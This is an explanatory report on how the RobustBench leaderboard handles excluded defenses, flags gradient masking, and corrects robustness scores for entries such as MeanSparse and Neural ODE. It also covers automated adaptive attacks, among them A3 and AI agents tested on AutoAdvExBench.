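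The defense by Alfarra and colleagues cannot add much robustness, because raising a classifier's confidence in its own answer does not change the answer. The defense flattens the loss, which hinders attacks that rely on the classifier's scores. Under RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label, robust accuracy was 66.6% with and without the defense. Adversarial examples made with APGD against the static model lowered it to 63.7% in both cases.

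AutoAttack can mislead when researchers use it outside its intended setting, as Mao and colleagues did. They ran it on the static model and passed its output to the full defense. When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original, so most of the images they passed on were unmodified. In the replication, this method gave a robust accuracy of 67.0%, compared with 63.9% for an attack that returned its best attempt for every image and 58.4% for BPDA with EoT on the full defense.

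The original evaluation of the defense by Yoon and colleagues used BPDA, which was unsuitable because an attacker can compute this defense's gradients directly. Computing them directly and averaging over 200 runs cut robust accuracy by more than half, to 33.7%. That is a real gain over an undefended classifier, but well below what adversarial training achieves.

The defenses in all nine papers were less robust than reported. Four of them weakened an already robust static model by 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points, and none significantly improved on static defenses. The most effective attack differed from defense to defense, although its components were already known. This supports the organizers' view that no fixed test yet works for these defenses.

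Some replications were not exact. The researchers had to rebuild one defense from its description and train their own model for another, and they ran the defense by Mao and colleagues on batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have weakened it. Croce and Hein, who helped create RobustBench, were among the researchers, so they were testing a type of defense that their own rules exclude. Their involvement matters less than it might elsewhere, because anyone can check whether an adversarial example fools a model. A larger limitation is that the nine defenses date from 2020 to 2022 and do not include purification with diffusion models, a newer type of image generator.

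One of the nine, a network with a Neural ODE block, is on the CIFAR-10 Linf leaderboard despite the rule.

### What happens to excluded defenses?

Developers of a randomized model can still test it with AutoAttack's "rand" version. This version runs APGD with the cross-entropy loss and with the untargeted DLR loss, using 20 EoT iterations for each, and leaves out FAB and Square Attack, according to the code's README, *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020). The README lists no equivalent version for defenses with an optimization loop. In September 2021, Croce and Hein added automatic checks that warn users when the standard version may be unsuitable.

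A result from the "rand" version does not qualify a defense for RobustBench. Neither the project's README nor its website's README mentions a separate ranking for excluded defenses. The closest thing is the table of nine randomized tests in Croce and Hein's 2020 paper, but that table was never a leaderboard.

Verifiably robust models may enter, and Croce and colleagues give a network on the CIFAR-10 Linf leaderboard as an example. It is less clear whether randomized smoothing may enter. This method classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, so one can prove, with high probability, that no small change to the image alters the result. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that such guarantees set it apart from most defenses that break the rules, but they state no exception to the ban on randomness.

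### Submitting a model

A new entry needs a publicly available paper that describes the method. A preprint is enough. The developers must also share the model's checkpoint, the file containing its trained parameters. If they make it public, the model can also join the Model Zoo. They can instead send it privately to the organizers, who then list the model only on the leaderboard.

To submit a model, developers run RobustBench's evaluation code, which records clean and robust accuracy in a file. They add details such as the architecture and the robust accuracy reported in the paper, then open a request on the project's GitHub page. The organizers repeat the standard evaluation.

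In the 2021 paper, Croce and colleagues also allowed temporary entries without a checkpoint, provided the developers had run AutoAttack. They marked these entries as unverified and reserved the right to remove them if the developers never supplied the checkpoint. Without a checkpoint, nobody else can repeat the evaluation or try a stronger attack, so an unverified score depends on the developers' own test.

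### How the rules developed

The table that Croce and Hein kept alongside AutoAttack in 2020 had looser entry rules than RobustBench. They invited suggestions for new defenses and tested any models they could get, whether public, supplied by the developers or retrained from published code. The table also included handwritten digits, which RobustBench does not cover. Its final version lists 44 CIFAR-10 Linf models, including one with a reported robust accuracy of 71.22% that scored 1.35% under AutoAttack.

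RobustBench appeared in October 2020, and its first paper restricted which models could enter, to exclude defenses that only made gradient-based attacks ineffective. The organizers maintained both RobustBench and Croce and Hein's own CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tables until September 2021, when Croce and Hein stopped updating the tables and referred readers to RobustBench.

A shorter version of the paper, for a workshop at ICLR 2021, sets out the same three restrictions that apply today. In it, Croce and colleagues required developers to make checkpoints available and did not discuss relaxing the restrictions. They said they knew of no competitive defense based solely on any of the three excluded techniques.

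In the October 2021 version, Croce and colleagues made explicit that checkpoints did not have to be public. They now applied the argument about competitive defenses only to zero gradients, and noted that randomization can improve robustness. They also promised to lift restrictions if reliable standardized tests became available, and said a possible next step was a standard test for test-time adaptive defenses.

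That promise has not yet led to a change. The project's README still listed all three restrictions in May 2026, more than four years later. The 2022 tests of adaptive defenses help explain why, because they produced a checklist for evaluators rather than a single attack that could replace case-by-case evaluation. The checklist's recommended steps are to try transferred, black-box and white-box attacks, add BPDA or EoT where needed, and then design an attack for the specific defense.

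### Do the rules steer research?

A leaderboard influences what people work on. If researchers can't get a randomized or adaptive defense ranked, they have a reason to choose something else, even if the excluded approach might eventually work better. Croce and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that their own restrictions could bias the field. Croce, Gowal and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the rules "may unnecessarily limit the development of robust models", and they still considered test-time adaptation promising despite their own disappointing results.

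The organizers reply that they do not want to discourage any line of research, but that progress depends on knowing which defenses work. They argue that reliable evaluation is not feasible without the restrictions, which they called unavoidable for a benchmark. They also said they were working to relax the rules as far as possible.

The earlier project RobustML shows why a more open approach is difficult. It collected developers' claims about their defenses and relied on other researchers to submit attacks, with no standard attack as a starting point. Croce and colleagues found that researchers submitted these evaluations too rarely to give a full picture of the field. If RobustBench accepted every defense, it would at least have an AutoAttack score for each, but it would depend on the same scarce volunteer work to check the scores that most needed checking.

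The evidence so far supports the organizers' view that these defenses cannot be ranked fairly today. It is weaker evidence that the excluded approaches can never work, because most of it concerns particular defenses that failed. A separate, clearly labeled list of the excluded defenses could reduce the bias without mixing unreliable scores into the main ranking, but someone would still have to design and run the attacks.

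## How do adaptive attacks flag and correct entries?

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model, so a defense can hinder all of them without being robust. To guard against this, RobustBench automatically warns when AutoAttack may have overestimated a model's robustness, and it counts stronger attacks from outsiders toward the ranking.

### The reliability flag

AutoAttack has three white-box attacks that use the model's gradients and a fourth, Square Attack, that does not. If the gradients are informative, Square Attack should succeed on almost none of the images on which the first three failed. If it succeeds on many of them, the gradients probably misdirected the white-box attacks, which is a sign of gradient masking.

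AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the white-box attacks, which is 20 images on CIFAR-10 and 10 on the smaller ImageNet sample. The leaderboard then flags the entry. Croce and colleagues introduced this rule because of one model, the k-winners-take-all network by Xiao and colleagues, on which Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 points. In 2021 it was the only flagged entry. A laboratory that skips Square Attack to save time, as Melis and colleagues suggest for ordinary robust models, will not see this warning.

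The automatic checks that Croce and Hein added in September 2021 look for models that break the entry rules. Before the attacks start, the code tests whether the model's outputs are random on a first batch of images and looks for signs of an optimization loop. It also checks the range of the outputs, because a model that returns probabilities instead of raw scores can make gradients vanish. The checks only warn the user, who has to decide what to do.

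### Submitting a stronger attack

Anyone who finds a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did can report it on the project's GitHub page, using a template for external evaluations. The attack can be adaptive (designed for that particular defense) or general. RobustBench ranks entries by the lowest accepted figure, so a new evaluation can lower an entry's score but never raise it.

On the CIFAR-10 Linf leaderboard, the best known figure is below the AutoAttack figure for 16 of 99 entries. In 11 of these, the difference is at most 0.13 points and comes from the developers' own tests, which combined AutoAttack with the MultiTargeted attack. The other 83 entries have the same figure in both columns. RobustBench lists only evaluations that lowered a score, so matching figures don't mean that anyone tried and failed to beat AutoAttack on those entries.

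The table shows the remaining five CIFAR-10 cases and all four CIFAR-100 cases.

| Entry | Dataset | AutoAttack | Best known | Drop, points | Attack behind the lower figure | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | CIFAR-10 | 18.50% | 7.40% | 11.10 | Square Attack, 30 restarts | Yes |
| Neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 7.08 | Examples made on the base model | Yes |
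| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 3.14 | APGD with BPDA | No |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 2.18 | APGD with BPDA | No |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 2.53 | APGD with BPDA | No |
| MixedNUTS | CIFAR-10 | 70.08% | 69.71% | 0.37 | Developers' adaptive attack | No |
| MixedNUTS | CIFAR-100 | 41.91% | 41.80% | 0.11 | Developers' adaptive attack | No |
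| Leading model, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 42.66% | 0.01 | MALT | No |
| Same method, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 38.83% | 38.77% | 0.06 | MALT | No |

### Repeated and transferred attacks

Xiao and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% for their k-winners-take-all network. A tiny change to the image can switch which signals get through each layer and make the output jump. A gradient describes the model only up to the next jump, so it is a poor guide for an attack. AutoAttack lowered the figure to 18.50%. The organizers then ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once, with different random patches each time, which lowered it to 7.40%.

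Even this figure is probably too high. A separate adaptive evaluation of a different k-winners-take-all network, also adversarially trained, left it with only 0.16% accuracy. That evaluation used an attack called NES, which smooths over the jumps by estimating a gradient from many random points near the image.

The Neural ODE entry takes an existing adversarially trained network, whose best known robust accuracy is 66.56%, and adds a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The combined model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, almost five points higher. The evaluators corrected this score with a transfer attack. They used APGD to make adversarial examples on the base network, where gradients work normally, and then tested the full model on them. Together with AutoAttack's own examples, these lowered the score to 64.20%, below that of the base network. The block seems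 to have obstructed AutoAttack without making the classifier more robust.

The corrections to MixedNUTS and those found with MALT are much smaller than the MeanSparse corrections. MixedNUTS combines an accurate but fragile network with a robust one, and its developers supplied the lower figures themselves. MALT, a general attack that Melamed and colleagues introduced in 2024, fooled the leading CIFAR-100 model on one more image and a smaller version of it on six more.

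### MeanSparse

MeanSparse is an add-on for models that have already gone through adversarial training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, inserted an extra operation before every activation function, the nonlinear step in each layer, and left the trained weights unchanged. A layer's signals are grouped into channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern. For every channel, the researchers calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its values over the training set. The operation replaces any value a that is close to the mean with the mean itself:

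output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, otherwise output = a

The constant α sets the width of the blocked band. With μ = 0, σ = 1 and α = 0.25, values of 0.10 and 0.24 both become 0, while 0.26 is unchanged. The rationale is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image's class but can be useful to an attacker.

MeanSparse raised the record robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.67% to 44.78% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy barely changed, and the method needs no retraining, only one pass over the training set.

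This defense poses the same difficulty as one that rounds pixel values, because the gradient is zero inside the blocked band. If a channel's values followed a bell curve, α = 0.25 would block about a fifth of them. The rest still pass gradients, so the model as a whole does not have the zero gradients that RobustBench prohibits. But an attacker who pushes a value from 0.24 to 0.26 makes the output jump from 0 to 0.26, and the gradient does not reflect this jump.

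BPDA restores the missing information by using a smooth approximation of the operation when computing gradients. Running both versions of APGD with BPDA lowered MeanSparse's best known robust accuracy to 73.10% on CIFAR-10 and 42.25% on CIFAR-100. MeanSparse now ranks second on both leaderboards, where its AutoAttack scores would have put it first.

Amini and colleagues knew that MeanSparse masks gradients, and they tested for it on a smaller network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. With α = 0.20, accuracy under Square Attack alone rose from 57.37% to 60.30%, which they took as a sign of real improvement. But this is poor evidence of improvement against the strongest attack, because Square Attack is weak against this network. APGD lowered accuracy to 50.37%, even with masked gradients.

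They also designed an adaptive attack, which maximizes

cross-entropy loss − λ · (change in the values that MeanSparse blocks)

The second term steers the perturbation toward values that pass through unchanged. This attack left 53.56% of images correctly classified, compared with 53.89% under ordinary PGD and 51.56% for the network without MeanSparse, so most of MeanSparse's gain appeared to hold. The attack probably lowered accuracy so little because it avoids the blocked values, whereas BPDA exploits them.

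The next table compares five MeanSparse entries with the models they modify. For the L2 and ImageNet leaderboards, the AutoAttack figures are from Amini and colleagues, and the final figures are from the README by Croce and colleagues.

| Leaderboard | Network | Base model, best known | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, best known | Final difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Linf | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% | −0.61 |
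| CIFAR-10, Linf | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% | −2.13 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | WideResNet-70-16 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-100, Linf | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% | −0.41 |
| ImageNet, Linf | Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% | −0.64 |

In a sixth pair, ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet, the model scores 58.22% with MeanSparse and 58.48% without it. In every pair, an apparent or claimed gain turned out to be a small loss, so no evidence remains that MeanSparse makes these models more robust.

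It is harder to say whether MeanSparse makes the models slightly less robust. The jump at the edge of the blocked band could help an attacker, and all six comparisons show lower robustness with MeanSparse. However, the MeanSparse models faced extra attacks that most of the base models did not. Extra attacks have lowered the scores of ordinary adversarially trained models by at most 0.13 points on these two CIFAR Linf leaderboards, so they probably explain only part of the difference.

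### What the flag misses

MeanSparse's developers say that it masks gradients, but RobustBench does not flag it. The flag detects masking only when it is severe enough for Square Attack's random search to find adversarial images that the gradient attacks missed. On adversarially trained networks, Square Attack is usually much weaker than the gradient attacks. In the ResNet-18 test above, it left accuracy about 10 points higher than APGD did. A defense can therefore weaken the gradient attacks by a few points without giving Square Attack an advantage.

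Someone could exploit this by taking a model on which Square Attack finds few adversarial examples and adding a component that blocks some of the gradients. The model would score higher under AutoAttack and might not trigger the flag.

Later evaluations lowered the robust accuracy of four entries on the CIFAR-10 Linf leaderboard by more than one point. The flag is raised for the two with the largest drops but not for the other two, both MeanSparse models. Another 32 of the 99 entries have "Unknown" in the flag column, probably because the organizers evaluated them before the flag existed. The highest-ranked of these is 30th. A raised flag is a good reason to distrust an AutoAttack score, but a "No" is only weak evidence that the score is reliable.

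Other tests for gradient masking may be more sensitive. The tool in *Auto-ART* (2026), which measures whether a gradient attack has converged, detected 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients. This is promising, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 64% to 100%.

### Reading the wrong column

The two robust accuracy columns are easy to confuse, and models rank differently depending on which one is used to sort the table. Sorting the CIFAR-10 Linf table by AutoAttack accuracy would put MeanSparse first and move the Neural ODE model from 16th place to fifth.

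In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel measured robustness with the AutoAttack column. By that measure, the most robust Linf model on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet is a MeanSparse network, although stronger evaluations had already removed all three from first place. The study's main results concern lost clean accuracy and do not depend on either column, but the mistake matters to anyone who uses the study to choose a robust model or measure progress.

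### Do defenses overfit to AutoAttack?

AutoAttack is public and never changes between entries, so developers can keep adjusting a defense until it scores well, even if they don't intend to cheat. Amini and colleagues, for example, tried several values of α and chose the one that gave the highest robust accuracy without much loss of clean accuracy. In their published comparisons, they measured robust accuracy with APGD, one of AutoAttack's components. If a wider blocked band hides more gradients, this procedure favors settings that hinder the test.

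Croce and colleagues acknowledge the risk and address it mainly through external evaluations. They regard AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, and they run further attacks themselves when the flag suggests a problem. They have also promised to replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently beats it on many models using similar computation.

The problem is more serious for some kinds of defense than others. Adversarial training changes a network's weights but adds nothing to block its gradients, so an adaptive attack has less to work around. Yao, Bielik and colleagues tested this in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), using a tool called A3 that searches for an attack suited to each model. On five adversarially trained models from RobustBench, A3 lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.08 points more than AutoAttack did. On 10 of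 the 24 defenses in the full study, many of which added new components, the difference was between 3.0 and 50.8 points.

This is fairly good evidence that AutoAttack scores for ordinary adversarially trained models are not badly inflated. It is not conclusive, because all the attacks A3 found for those five models were variants of APGD, and both tools would have missed a weakness that APGD cannot exploit.

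### Automating adaptive attacks

External evaluations depend on someone having the time and skill to design an attack. A3 automates part of this by combining known techniques. It first tries removing components of the network or replacing them with smooth approximations. It then tests different attacks, loss functions and settings on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, and repeats the comparison on more images. After finding a good attack, it searches for another that works on the images the first one failed on, building a sequence of up to three.

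Adaptive attacks take a search because the best stand-in varies by defense. For a defense that encodes each pixel value as a series of on-off signals, treating the encoding as the identity function left 18.5% of images correctly classified, while using a small trained network left 3.7%. For a defense based on JPEG compression, the identity function made the attack stronger, leaving 9.6% correctly classified compared with 14.9% for the trained network.

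A3's results also depend on how much time each attack is allowed. On an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 64.91% under AutoAttack and 63.56% under A3's normal search. It fell to 17.70% when Yao and colleagues allowed each attack up to 30 seconds per image, but running the resulting attack took 38 hours. A3 can also only recombine techniques that people have already put into it.

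AI agents could in principle go further, because they can read a defense's code and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 51 implementations of image defenses from 46 papers, and on 24 simplified versions written as exercises. An agent received the code and 1,000 images, and had to return altered images within a fixed budget. It succeeded if the defense's accuracy on the altered images fell below half its clean accuracy.

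An agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the published defenses, breaking 11 of 51 (21%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the exercises, with 18 of 24 (75%). The same attack methods apply to both groups, so the difference suggests that much of the difficulty comes from working with real research code.

The researchers divided each attack into four steps, which shows where the best agent failed on the published defenses:

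| Step | Defenses completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense correctly on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step gradient attack | 13 |
| Carry out a full PGD attack | 11 |

More attempts failed at the first step, before any attack had begun, than at any later step. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Gradient masking was also an obstacle. In one case, an agent replaced a component with a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the pixel values, which is useless for an attack. When a full PGD attack failed because of masked gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

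These agents date from early 2025, and much stronger ones are now available, so 21% probably understates what current agents can do. Many of the failures were ordinary programming problems, which newer models handle far better. The benchmark's success criterion is also stricter than RobustBench needs. MeanSparse lost first place on CIFAR-10 after an attack lowered its robust accuracy by about two points, to 73.10%, but that attack would have counted as a failure in this benchmark, where the threshold for that model would be 46.80%.

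The *Auto-ART* tool includes a fast screening score that put about 91% of pairs among ten leading CIFAR-10 entries in the same order as AutoAttack. The score can save computing time, but because it closely reproduces AutoAttack's ranking, it may also reproduce AutoAttack's mistakes. A better test of a tool for correcting entries is whether it can find adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed.
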